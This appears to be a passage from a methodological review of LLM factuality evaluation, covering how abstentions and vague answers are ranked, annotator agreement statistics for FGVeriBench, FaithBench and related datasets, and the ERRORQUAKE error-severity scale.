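Better references and prompts would fix these errors, but they wouldn't settle whether "more factual" describes a single quantity. Huang, Yang and Arase assume that it does. They argue that giving an answer an absolute score is difficult, but that comparing two answers should be feasible. To get from such comparisons to one scale, three premises are needed:

1. For any two answers to a question, either one is more factual or they are equally factual.
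2. The comparisons are consistent, so if A is more factual than B, and B is more factual than C, then A is more factual than C.
3. The comparison depends on the question, the answers and the facts, and not on who is asking or why.

Given premises 1 and 2, anyone can rank the answers to a question, with ties where necessary, and score each answer by how many others it beats. Premise 3 means that the ranking is the same for everyone. DiVA's design relies on all three premises, since it gives each answer a single number without using any information about the user.

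There are good reasons to hold this view. People easily agree on extreme cases, such as "1869" versus a story about Harold Pym. Best-of-N selection must also pick one answer, and a single scale provides a way to do so. Premise 2 seems reasonable too, though a careless judge can violate it. A judge who has three criteria and prefers whichever answer wins on two of them can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

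Premises 1 and 3 are harder to defend together. As answers to the Suez question, "1868" is false but off by only a year, while "the nineteenth century" is true but vague. A historian checking a manuscript would prefer the true answer, but someone drawing a rough timeline would get more use from the false one. It isn't obvious that either answer is more factual in itself, or that they are equally factual.

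The alternative is a partial order, in which some pairs of answers have no ranking. Let $T(a)$ be how free an answer is from false claims, and $I(a)$ how much correct information it gives about what was asked. Then one answer is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on both counts:

$$a \succeq b \iff T(a) \ge T(b) \ \text{ and } \ I(a) \ge I(b)$$

"1869" is more factual than "the 1860s" because both are true and "1869" is more informative. But "the 1860s" and "1869, after eleven months of digging" can't be ranked against each other, because the second answer is more informative but gets the digging time wrong.

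### Where an abstention belongs

An abstention avoids false claims by giving no information. It therefore ranks below every true, informative answer in the partial order and above a plainly wrong one, which is equally uninformative and also false. Using a single scale also requires deciding how far above and below these answers it should be.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make that decision explicit. They propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect this score from answering:

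$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only above the threshold.

If the points are rescaled so that a mistake scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores the threshold, $t$. At a threshold of 0.9, an abstention scores almost as much as a correct answer, while at 0 it scores the same as a mistake, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading encourages models to guess, since a guess might earn a point and an abstention can't.

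For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, an abstention falls between a correct answer and a wrong one, so FGVeriBench's order for the Alice Delamar answers is sound. Comparing an abstention with other middling answers is harder, and existing schemes do it in very different ways. In FactForm, a grader designed by Feng and colleagues, an LLM judge fills in a form and a program converts the entries into a score.

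| Scheme | "I don't know" | Correct answer with a false addition | True but incomplete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVeriBench | middle rank in the one published case | no published case | "Venice" in the middle, "George VI" last |
| CAP-Correctness | no class | sixth of eight | fifth of eight |
| Factual correctness, as Valjakka and colleagues define it | not a hallucination | hallucination | not a hallucination |
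| FactForm, before a small final adjustment | 0 | 0.25 if the error concerns the thing asked | 0.6 if the retrieved evidence doesn't settle it |

CAP-Correctness has no good place for an abstention. An annotator could treat it as a partial answer with all of the information missing, which would rank it above a correct answer with a false addition, or as an invalid answer, which would rank it near the bottom even though it asserts nothing incorrect. The CAP formula would give it 0.3 if the inference model classified it as neutral in both directions, about the same as a valid alternative answer. Yotkova and colleagues could easily add a ninth class for abstentions, but they would have to decide where to rank it.

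In FactForm, an abstention gets the same score as a wrong answer. An answer gets 0.5 if it differs from the reference, the evidence doesn't cover it and the judge is unsure, so a doubtful guess outranks "I don't know". This scoring makes sense for estimating the probability that an answer is correct, as Feng and colleagues wanted to do, but it would be a bad way to choose which answer to show a patient.

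Other benchmarks usually give no credit for abstentions. Kalai and colleagues found this in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric under which an abstention may still score lower than a "fair" response containing hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes four other well-known benchmarks for not distinguishing a sensible abstention from a failure.

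Some newer work treats the value of an abstention as a choice. The index in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, scores wrong guesses lower than abstentions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining during training directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. If the right reward depends on whether accuracy or avoiding hallucination matters more, the facts alone can't determine where an abstention ranks.

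### True but vague

The amount of detail in an answer raises the same problem. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) point out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly answer "When was Barack Obama born?" Most datasets store only the detailed version, so the vaguer answer counts as wrong. They had a language model add vaguer correct answers to 12,452 questions. Each question's answers are ordered from most to least specific, so Fiona Lewis's birthplace is listed as Westcliff-on-Sea, then Essex, then England.

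Each answer gets two scores, accuracy and informativeness. Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches any entry in the list and 0 otherwise. Informativeness is $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$ if the answer matches entry $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, so Westcliff-on-Sea, the first entry, gets 1 and Essex, further down the list, gets less. An abstention gets 0 for informativeness and is left out of the accuracy calculation.

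Separate scores for accuracy and informativeness were useful when Yona and colleagues compared ways of getting answers from Google's PaLM 2 models. In one set of results, telling the model that it could say "I don't know" reduced errors from 42% to 31% of answers, but the model abstained on 17% of questions. Neither method was better on both scores.

Another method samples several answers and has a model state what they have in common. Asked when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave three different dates in 1958, and the common part, "1958", was correct. This method was more accurate and more informative than the standard one, and it abstained on only 6% of questions. A partial order can therefore still produce a clear winner. When it doesn't, the reason is that one method improved in one respect by giving up something in another.

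Combining the two scores into one requires choosing a value for $\lambda$, because the facts about Fiona Lewis and Essex don't determine it. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, an answer one level vaguer than the best keeps 90% of its value, and if it is 1, the answer keeps only 37%. FactForm assigns 0.85 to a vaguer answer that the evidence doesn't settle, which is also a choice.

The partial order still limits which weights are reasonable. Suppose someone values abstentions at 0.5, by setting Kalai and colleagues' threshold there, and vaguer answers at 0.37. "I don't know" would then score higher than "Essex", although "Essex" is true and tells the asker more. No reasonable user wants that, so a true and informative answer must always be worth more than an abstention. Within such limits, the weights depend on what the answers are for.

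This is why premises 1 and 3 can't both be true. Someone who knows what the answers are for can fix the weights and rank every pair, but the ranking may change with the purpose. Without a known purpose, one answer ranks above another only if it does so under every reasonable set of weights. Calling one answer simply more factual than the other is safe for those pairs and questionable for the rest.

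Two of FGVeriBench's four published rankings pass this test. Whatever the weights, "American" beats the abstention, which beats "French", and "Dis Pater" beats "Pluto", which beats "Hades". The top two *King's Speech* answers are close to a tie, and the place of "Venice" depends on whether one reads it as a statement or as a step. The partial order also leaves out how wrong a false answer is, so it can't put "1868" above the Harold Pym story for being only one year off, which would be a judgment of severity.

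Using a partial order wouldn't be difficult. DiVA learns from pairs of answers, so its makers could leave out the incomparable pairs, much as Yotkova and colleagues leave out ties. Best-of-N selection would still need weights, but a hospital and a quiz app could each choose their own. Benchmark makers could also label each middling answer as abstaining, incomplete, vague or merely wordy. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) already does part of this by counting correct, refused and wrong answers separately for questions from HotpotQA, 2Wiki and Musique, the three multi-hop sources of FGVeriBench.

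## How far annotators agree on degrees of factuality

If the order of two answers can depend on what they are for, even careful annotators will sometimes disagree, and an agreement rate doesn't separate their disagreements from those caused by carelessness. Huang, Yang and Arase report that the graduate students who checked FGVeriBench's rankings had an agreement rate of 64.8%, and take this as a sign that the task is hard. Depending on what the rate measures, which the paper doesn't explain, it could also mean that the check caught few bad rankings.

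### Correcting for luck

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers usually average it over all pairs. It is easy to understand, but some of the agreement happens by chance. Two people who label answers true or false by tossing coins will agree about half the time. If they know that nine in ten answers are true and label that share true at random, they will agree on about 82% of the answers without reading any.

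Cohen's kappa removes the luck. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement between two annotators, and $p_e$ the agreement that would arise by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Kappa counts every disagreement equally, which makes little sense for ordered labels. Weighted kappa counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two labels are:

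$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that one annotator put in class $i$ and the other in class $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The weight $w_{ij}$ is usually the distance $|i-j|$ (linear weighting) or its square (quadratic weighting).

Suppose two pairs of annotators each label 30 answers as Correct, Intermediate or Incorrect, and every annotator uses each label ten times:

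| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say Correct | 7 | 4 |
| Both say Intermediate | 4 | 10 |
| Both say Incorrect | 7 | 4 |
| One step apart | 12 | 0 |
| Correct against Incorrect | 0 | 12 |
| Raw agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.70 | −0.20 |

Raw agreement and plain kappa are the same for both pairs. But the annotators in pair A are never more than one step apart, while those in pair B completely contradict each other on 12 of 30 answers. This makes pair B's labels unsuitable for building a ranking, and only the weighted measures reflect the difference between the pairs.

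Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two labels for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two labels picked at random from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses how to measure distance, which determines whether the order of the labels affects alpha.

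The intraclass correlation is for numeric scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

If the three labels in the table are scored as 1, 2 and 3, the simplest version gives 0.71 for pair A and −0.18 for pair B. Alpha with squared distances gives almost identical values. The choice between these measures therefore matters much less than whether the measure accounts for the order of the labels.

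Correcting for chance can also produce very low agreement scores. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical experts judge whether sections of chatbot answers to health questions contained an error. Two experts judged 114 of the sections and agreed on 92 (81%), yet alpha was only 0.05. They agreed that 90 sections contained an error and that 2 did not. About 89% of all their verdicts were "error". Experts who gave verdicts at random at that rate would disagree on about 20% of sections, close to the 19% on which the real experts disagreed.

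An alpha this low (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.27) doesn't mean that the experts were guessing. Somebody had already flagged or disputed nearly all the sections, so there were too few clean ones to show whether the experts could recognize them. When one label is this common, a paper should report the raw agreement, the coefficient and the label counts, because any one of them alone is misleading.

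### What the 64.8% could mean

Each of the three students voted on whether the LLM's order was right, and Huang, Yang and Arase discarded a question if at least two of them voted no. With three yes-or-no votes, either everyone agrees or two people outvote one. In a split vote, one of the three possible pairs agrees. If $u$ is the share of questions with a unanimous vote, the average agreement between pairs is therefore

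$$A = u + \frac{1-u}{3}$$

The 64.8% "agreement rate" could be either the pairwise agreement $A$ or the unanimous share $u$. If it is $A$, the students were unanimous on only about 47% of the questions. If it is $u$, pairwise agreement was about 77%. The figure could also be a kappa of 0.648 written as a percentage, which would be a much better result, but people don't usually call a kappa a rate.

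Neither of the two likelier readings corrects for chance, and the size of the correction depends on how often the students voted yes:

| Share of "yes" votes | Pairwise agreement by chance | Corrected, if pairs agreed on 64.8% | Corrected, if pairs agreed on 76.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 68% | −0.10 | 0.27 |

If the LLM judge was reasonably accurate, the students accepted most of its rankings, so the lower rows are more realistic. Three students who each accepted a random 77% of the rankings without reading them would reach a pairwise agreement of 64.8%. They would have to accept 86% to reach a unanimous share of 64.8%.

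The students presumably read the answers, but a coefficient near zero would mean that they had no shared view of which orders were bad, and the check was meant to find those. It wouldn't prove that the labels are bad, because most of the orders could be right, with so few bad ones that agreement about them barely affects the coefficient.

The students saw the LLM's order first, which probably made them more likely to vote yes. This usually raises raw agreement, so the 64.8% is likely higher than it would have been if they had ranked the answers from scratch. Deferring to the LLM could also lower agreement, if one student accepted nearly everything while the other two checked carefully. Publishing each student's share of yes votes would show whether this happened.

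A weighted coefficient can't help, because a "no" vote doesn't show how wrong the student thought the order was. A student who would swap the two nearly tied Colin Firth answers votes "no", and so does a student who thinks the whole order is reversed.

Discarding a question after two "no" votes removes some bad labels. If each of the three students independently has a 70% chance of spotting a wrong order, at least two will spot it 78% of the time. If seeing the proposed order lowers each student's chance to 40%, at least two will spot it only 35% of the time, and about two thirds of the wrong orders will stay in the benchmark.

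The rule also removes the questions on which human judgments differ from the LLM judge's, probably including many with debatable middle answers. The remaining questions are easier for any verifier whose judgments are similar to the LLM judge's.

The benchmark keeps questions that received a single no vote and doesn't mark them in the ranking. If the students rarely outvoted the LLM, these questions make up roughly a third or a half of the benchmark, depending on how one interprets the 64.8%. A verifier whose judgment matches the dissenting student's on one of these questions loses points, even though that student was trained.

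### Agreement falls as middle labels come in

The middle of the scale causes much of the disagreement. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected 660 summaries that ten language models had written of 66 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspicious spans of text in each summary and gave each span one of three labels. A summary with nothing marked counted as consistent. From best to worst, the order was:

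- **Consistent:** the passage supports the text.
- **Benign:** the text is clearly a hallucination, but it is true or sensible enough that a reader would accept it.
- **Questionable:** people could disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.
- **Unwanted:** the text is a clear hallucination with no such excuse.

Each summary then took the worst label that an annotator had given to any of its spans, a method called worst-pooling. One invented date makes a summary unwanted, however good the rest of it is. Bao and colleagues measured agreement on these summary labels with Krippendorff's alpha:

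| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent against unwanted | 0.748 |
| Consistent or benign against unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.58 |

Annotators agree fairly well when only the two extreme labels are counted, and less well as the middle labels are included. Some of the last drop may come from how alpha was calculated. If it ignored the order of the three labels, a disagreement between "questionable" and "unwanted" counted as much as one between "consistent" and "unwanted".

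The labels can also cause disagreement because "benign" describes how harmful a hallucination is, while "questionable" describes how sure people are that a span is one. A questionable span might not be a hallucination, yet it ranks below a benign one, which definitely is. Two annotators can see the same flaw and choose different labels because one is more confident that it is a hallucination.

Worst-pooling, which gives a summary the label of its worst span, increases this disagreement. Suppose two annotators agree on four harmless spans, but one of them also notices a fifth that contradicts the passage. Their labels for the summary are then at or near opposite ends of the scale, even though they agreed on four of the five spans.

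These figures describe difficult cases, because Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed on. The annotators worked alone in a first round, but they had help in a second, when they discussed their disagreements and could keep or change their labels. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as 0. Discussion can reveal overlooked errors, but it can also lead annotators to defer to the most confident person, and a higher alpha afterward doesn't show which happened.

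The middle labels are useful despite the low agreement. If only unwanted hallucinations count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the fourth-lowest hallucination rate of the ten models, at 49%. If questionable and benign ones count too, its rate is 84%, tied for seventh-lowest. In about a fifth of its summaries, the worst problem was a benign hallucination, often background detail that a reader might welcome. Binary labels would have to group these summaries with either the clean ones or the fabricated ones.

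### Why the published figures don't line up

It is tempting to set FGVeriBench's 64.8% beside the higher figures for other datasets and conclude that its labels are worse. But the figures measure different things:

| Dataset | Who is compared | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVeriBench | three students | whether a displayed order is right | 64.8%, statistic not named |
| FaithBench | two or three annotators, after discussion | two or three classes | alpha 0.58 to 0.748 |
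| CAP-Correctness | a person and an LLM | eight classes | kappa 0.779, quadratic 0.879 |
| The 900 answers of Valjakka and colleagues | two people working independently | hallucination or not | kappa 0.808, raw 90.3% |
| STAR | two PhD students and an LLM | order of widely separated answers | over 85% |

CAP-Correctness has the highest coefficient, a kappa of 0.779. Claude wrote each answer to fit a particular class, and Yotkova and colleagues then had annotators relabel 1,638 answers, with one person per answer. The kappa therefore measures how closely the annotators' labels matched the classes Claude was told to write for, not how closely annotators agreed with each other. An answer written to fit a class should also be easier to label than a model's attempt at a correct answer.

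Kappa rises to 0.825 with linear weighting and 0.879 with quadratic weighting. Yotkova and colleagues correctly infer that most disagreements were between nearby classes, but those disagreements may not be harmless. If the classes are numbered from one to eight, quadratic weighting gives a weight of 1 to a confusion between neighbors and 49 to a confusion between the two extremes. A true but incomplete answer and a correct answer with a false addition are neighbors, and the boundary between them is the most important one on the scale for anyone studying hallucination. Annotators could often confuse these two classes and still reach a weighted kappa of 0.879.

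Valjakka and colleagues report the most trustworthy agreement figure. Two people applied the same written rule to 300 answers without seeing each other's labels, and nobody corrected the labels before calculating agreement. The rule covered refusals, vague answers and true additions. Kappa was higher on HotpotQA (0.832) than on TruthfulQA (0.690), whose questions about popular misconceptions leave more room for argument, although the confidence intervals overlap.

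This kappa is close to the plain one for CAP-Correctness, but the raw agreement rates differ. CAP-Correctness has two labels, so annotators would have agreed on about half of the answers by chance, and they agreed on 90.3%. With eight classes of nearly equal size, chance agreement is only about 12.5%, so a kappa of 0.779 corresponds to raw agreement of about 81%.

STAR is the closest to FGVeriBench in design. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, needed rankings of long answers to test an automatic grading method. They had GPT-4o rank ten models' answers to each question, then divided each ranking into equal groups and kept the answer at the same position in each group. With five groups of two, for example, they might keep the answers ranked 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. This avoids comparisons between closely ranked answers, which LLM judges handle inconsistently.

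Two PhD students then annotated a random sample, and over 85% of the rankings were consistent with their judgment. Most of the mismatches involved answers that differed only in small details or emphasis, even though the method was supposed to separate such answers.

Whether 85% is high depends on how consistency is defined. Two random rankings of five answers have a 1 in 120 chance of matching completely, but on average they agree on half of the pairs. In addition, the students were judging the general quality of long answers, and factual accuracy is only one part of that quality. Yu and colleagues describe STAR as a way to validate metrics and say its success doesn't justify using LLM rankings as a general evaluation method.

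FGVeriBench also takes its answers from separate classes, so annotators should rarely have to rank answers that are similarly factual. Agreement could reasonably be expected to be at least as high as STAR's, but it is lower, which may mean that the middle class overlaps with the other two. The four published rankings, which place a correct but wordy answer second, also suggest this overlap.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

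Dataset builders have usually treated disagreement as noise and removed it through discussion, majority votes or deletion. They could instead treat it as information, and record the disagreement when competent people are divided over an answer rather than keep only a single label.

Cecil and Freedman had medical professionals, students and AI researchers do a first pass of annotation on chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Annotators disagreed on 402 of the 1,741 sections that made factual claims. The researchers also had GPT-5 search the answers for errors. They then sent 834 sections, most of them disputed, to medical experts and professional fact-checkers for a ruling.

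In about 70% of comparisons between a first-pass annotator and a medical expert, the expert saw an error where the annotator had seen none. The reverse happened in under 3%. Some of this imbalance comes from how the sections were selected, since many were included only because GPT-5 had flagged something the annotators hadn't. But the experts usually confirmed an error, and in 35% of their initial judgments they called it major. Most of the first-pass disagreement therefore seems to come from annotators overlooking errors, which a majority vote does little to correct.

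The typical first-pass annotator found only 21% of the errors in the labels that the medical experts had helped to settle. If three such annotators worked independently and all errors were equally easy to spot, at least one would notice about 51% of the errors, but two or more would notice only about 11%, so a majority vote would discard most of the errors the group had found.

Deleting disputed sections can be even worse. When Cecil and Freedman kept only the sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed, the remaining 1,339 sections contained just six errors. GPT-5's precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 2% against those labels and 90% when the experts' rulings were included. The 90% is somewhat inflated, because GPT-5's own flags partly determined which sections the experts saw. Even so, the model's measured precision depends heavily on how disputed sections are handled.

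Some of the disagreement that remained after expert review seems informative. Medical experts and fact-checkers agreed in 73% of comparisons. When they disagreed, the experts were about twice as likely to be the ones who saw an error, perhaps because they used clinical experience that a search of published sources doesn't provide. Cecil and Freedman treat the two groups as separate perspectives and don't declare either one correct. They also acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether a disagreement reflects a real difference of opinion, tiredness or a wrong click.

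*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) let GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash challenge existing labels by looking for hallucinations in two older sets of news summaries. In one set, SummEval, three experts had scored each summary for consistency from 1 to 5. A later conversion to binary labels counted a summary as consistent if all three experts gave it a 5, and as a hallucination otherwise.

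Two of the researchers reviewed 141 summaries for which the original label and the two models' verdicts did not all match. They could see the label, both verdicts and the models' explanations. The reviewers agreed with each other on 87.8% of the cases from one dataset and 83% from the other. When both models' verdicts differed from the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 70 of 84 cases.

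Atasoy and colleagues conclude that the old labels underestimate the models. That is plausible, but their procedure favors the models. The reviewers had no fixed definition of hallucination. If they couldn't settle a disagreement, a majority of five votes decided it, and the models under evaluation cast two of them.

The published counts also suggest that the models' reasons persuaded reviewers. When one or both models challenged a label by identifying a specific phrase as hallucinated, reviewers accepted the challenge in 72 of 78 cases. They accepted 28 of the 63 challenges claiming that a summary contained no hallucination. Real errors may be easy to recognize once pointed out, or a confident explanation may make a harmless phrase look suspicious. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the models' reasons can influence reviewers, but measuring the effect would require a comparison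 group that reviewed the same summaries without them.

Developers of benchmarks with ranked labels should first check disagreements for oversights, then keep any that remain. A second look would probably resolve a dispute over when the Suez Canal opened, but it wouldn't resolve one over how to rank two correct answers about Colin Firth. For disputes like the latter, developers could record a tie or publish the votes.

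### Agreed labels that are wrong

Annotators can agree perfectly on a label that is wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, rechecked 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each item has a document, a statement, and a label for whether the document supports the statement. The team used language models to find suspicious labels, and then people read 344 of the items. These reviewers judged 117 labels wrong and 159 items ambiguous, together about 16% of the collection. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the items on which all the models' answers matched the label.

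The two people assigned to each item in this review initially agreed only 52.4% of the time, and they had to revisit many of the disputed cases. In one ambiguous item, the verdict depended on knowing that the Red Devils are Manchester United. Other cases depended on precision, such as whether a document that gives a figure of 1000.3 supports a statement that says 1000. A yes-or-no label is the wrong kind for that question because it can't record a near match, as a graded label could.

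Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of the verifiers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The cleaning may have favored large language models, because Seo and colleagues used four of them to select the labels that people would review. They excluded those four from the comparison but kept other models from the same companies.

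Agreement statistics can't detect mistakes that annotators share. *DeepFact*, by Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, makes this point about specialists, who got only 60.8% of the hidden test claims right when working alone. If two such specialists gave independent yes-or-no verdicts, they would agree on about 52% of the claims, and 29% of those agreed verdicts would be wrong. If both tended to miss the same errors, they would agree more often, and a larger share of the agreed verdicts would be wrong.

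Valjakka and colleagues warn that annotators who all apply a faithfulness rule can agree closely without measuring factual correctness. For example, two annotators who both reject "Paris, which lies on the Seine" as unsupported agree perfectly, even though the answer is true.

Hidden test items with known correct labels can catch these mistakes. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues made them a quarter of each specialist's workload. FGVeriBench could do the same with much less effort by taking 100 questions whose answer order is beyond dispute, swapping the best and worst answers, and mixing these questions in with the others. The number of swapped orders that the students accepted would show how reliable their approval of the rest is.

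## How bad an error is: severity scales

A ranking that every annotator approves still doesn't show how bad the answers in it are. Here are two invented sets of answers, with severities on a scale from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a fabrication:

| Rank | When did the Titanic sink? | Severity | Who designed the Sydney Opera House? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 15, 1912 | 0 | Jørn Utzon | 0 |
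| 2 | April 14, 1912 | 0.5 | Eero Saarinen | 3 |
| 3 | April 10, 1912 | 1 | Clara Venn, who sketched it in a lighthouse in 1931 | 4 |

The Titanic left Southampton on April 10 and hit the iceberg on April 14, so even the worst answer in the first set is an understandable slip. In the second set, Saarinen was a real architect who sat on the jury that chose Utzon's design, but Clara Venn never existed. A verifier that swaps the bottom two answers loses the same credit in either set. Averaging ranks over many questions doesn't fix this, because every question contributes one first, one second and one third place.

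FGVeriBench has the same limitation. Its third-ranked answers are supposed to contain severe errors, but one of them just has "Hades" instead of "Dis Pater". To distinguish slips from fabrications, benchmark makers need a severity scale whose levels mean the same thing on every question.

### From trivial imprecision to fabrication

ERRORQUAKE, a benchmark from June 2026, scores answers from 0 to 4 in half steps. A language model wrote its 10,000 questions, which cover eight subjects at five levels of difficulty. The levels have these anchors, here in shortened form:

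| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | correct and complete |
| 0.5 | trivial imprecision, such as a date off by one where it doesn't matter |
| 1.0 | minor imprecision, such as a wrong middle name |
| 1.5 | imprecision that could lead a reader to a modestly wrong conclusion |
| 2.0 | moderate error, such as the wrong year for a major event |
| 2.5 | several wrong claims, or one that is central to the question |
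| 3.0 | an answer built around a wrong central claim, such as the wrong person |
| 3.5 | an invention limited to part of the answer |
| 4.0 | a largely invented answer, such as a court case that never happened |

The anchors combine distance from the truth, importance to the question, and whether the model made something up, and these can conflict. "1868" for the opening of the Suez Canal could get 0.5 as a date off by one year, or 2.0 as the wrong year for a major event. A small invented detail gets 3.5, while naming entirely the wrong person gets 3.0.

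Two LLM judges score each answer against a reference answer and the full list of anchors. If their scores are within one point of each other, the benchmark uses the average. Otherwise, a third judge scores the answer and the benchmark uses the median. Any result above 0 counts as an error.

ERRORQUAKE's makers tested 21 open-weight models and summarized each model's errors with a formula from seismology, the Gutenberg–Richter law, which describes how earthquakes become rarer as they get stronger. If $N(m)$ is the number of errors with a severity of at least $m$, then

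$$\log_{10} N(m) = a - b\,m$$

where $a$ depends on the total number of errors. The slope $b$ shows how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. If $b$ is 1, errors of severity 3 or more are a tenth as common as errors of severity 2 or more. A lower $b$ means a heavier tail, with severe errors making up a larger share of the total. The makers estimate it with

$$\hat b = \frac{0.434}{\bar m - m_{\min} + 0.25}$$

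Here $m_{\min}$ is a cutoff below which errors are ignored, and $\bar m$ is the average severity of the errors at or above it. The 0.25 is half the distance between adjacent levels, and 0.434 is the base-10 logarithm of $e$.

Suppose model A makes ten errors, seven of severity 0.5 and one each of 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0. Their average is 1.25. With a cutoff of 0.5, the slope is

$$\hat b = \frac{0.434}{1.25 - 0.5 + 0.25} = 0.43$$

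Model B also makes ten errors, two of severity 0.5, two of 1.0, five of 2.0 and one of 2.5. Their average is 1.55, which gives a slope of 0.33. Model B therefore seems to have the heavier tail, although only model A fabricated anything. Raising the cutoff to 2.0 leaves three errors for model A and six for model B, and the order reverses:

| Cutoff | Slope for model A | Slope for model B | Heavier tail |
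|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.33 | B |
| 2.0 | 0.35 | 1.30 | A |

Either cutoff is acceptable. With the low one, the slope mostly describes how a model's minor errors compare with its moderate ones, and with the high one it describes only the worst errors. But slopes are comparable only if they use the same cutoff, and ERRORQUAKE chooses a separate cutoff for each model.

### Two models with the same error rate

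ERRORQUAKE's main claim is that models with the same error rate can differ greatly in how severe their errors are. Its leading example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. Both have an error rate of about 0.586, but DeepSeek's slope is 0.655 and Ministral's is 1.122, so DeepSeek should have the heavier tail. The makers also published how many errors to expect per million questions, and these counts don't fit that picture:

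| Severity at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

Ministral has more errors at most of these thresholds, and the two models are nearly tied at 3.0. If either model is better for avoiding severe errors, it is DeepSeek.

The contradiction comes from using different cutoffs for the two models. In the full run, the makers fitted DeepSeek's slope to all of its errors, starting at 0.5, but Ministral's only to errors of 2.5 or more, which were 231 out of 5,700. The counts in the table give DeepSeek a slope of 0.93 above 2.5, which shrinks the gap between the models from 0.47 to 0.19. The remaining gap is about one standard error, because the counts correspond to only 44 answers from DeepSeek and 73 from Ministral. When the makers refitted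 Ministral with a cutoff of 0.5, its slope was 0.534, lower than DeepSeek's 0.655.

The same problem affects their finding about model size. With a separate cutoff for each model, the correlation between size and slope is −0.562 across 14 models, which suggests that larger models have heavier tails. With a cutoff of 1.5 for every model it is +0.837, and with 0.5 it is +0.793. The makers' explanation is that larger models have fewer moderate errors relative to minor ones, but that their severe errors become rarer more slowly as severity rises. Both claims could be true, as they are for model A in the invented example. Neither would show that large models are more dangerous, because Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, two of the smallest models, have more than 50,000 errors of severity 3 or higher per million questions, while Qwen3-Next-80B has about 3,000.

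The broader claim holds up better than the example. With a cutoff of 2.0 for every model, 38 pairs of models with similar error rates still have clearly different slopes, but only 2 pairs do with a cutoff of 3.0, which leaves few errors to count.

### Judges who can't agree on half a point

The slopes are only as good as the scores behind them. Three people rated 519 answers, and their averaged scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.85. The reliability $r$ of a single rater and the reliability $R_k$ of an average over $k$ raters are related by

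$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

so 0.85 for three people implies about 0.65 for one. The two LLM judges had a quadratic weighted kappa of just 0.374, and this kind of kappa is usually close to an intraclass correlation. By the same formula, averaging two such judges gives a reliability of about 0.54, so the pair is still less reliable than one person.

ERRORQUAKE attributes the low agreement between judges partly to the number of levels, since judges match by chance less often on a nine-level scale than on a three-level one. But kappa already corrects for chance, and quadratic weighting barely penalizes a half-point difference, so the judges must often have differed by more than that.

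The ranking of models by slope also depends on the fine levels. When the makers merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and with five levels the correlation was 0.16. This is a weakness, because the human rater in a pilot study reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels and seldom used most of the half steps. Averaging also produces half steps, so a score of 2.5 can mean that both judges saw a substantial error or that one gave 2.0 and the other 3.0.

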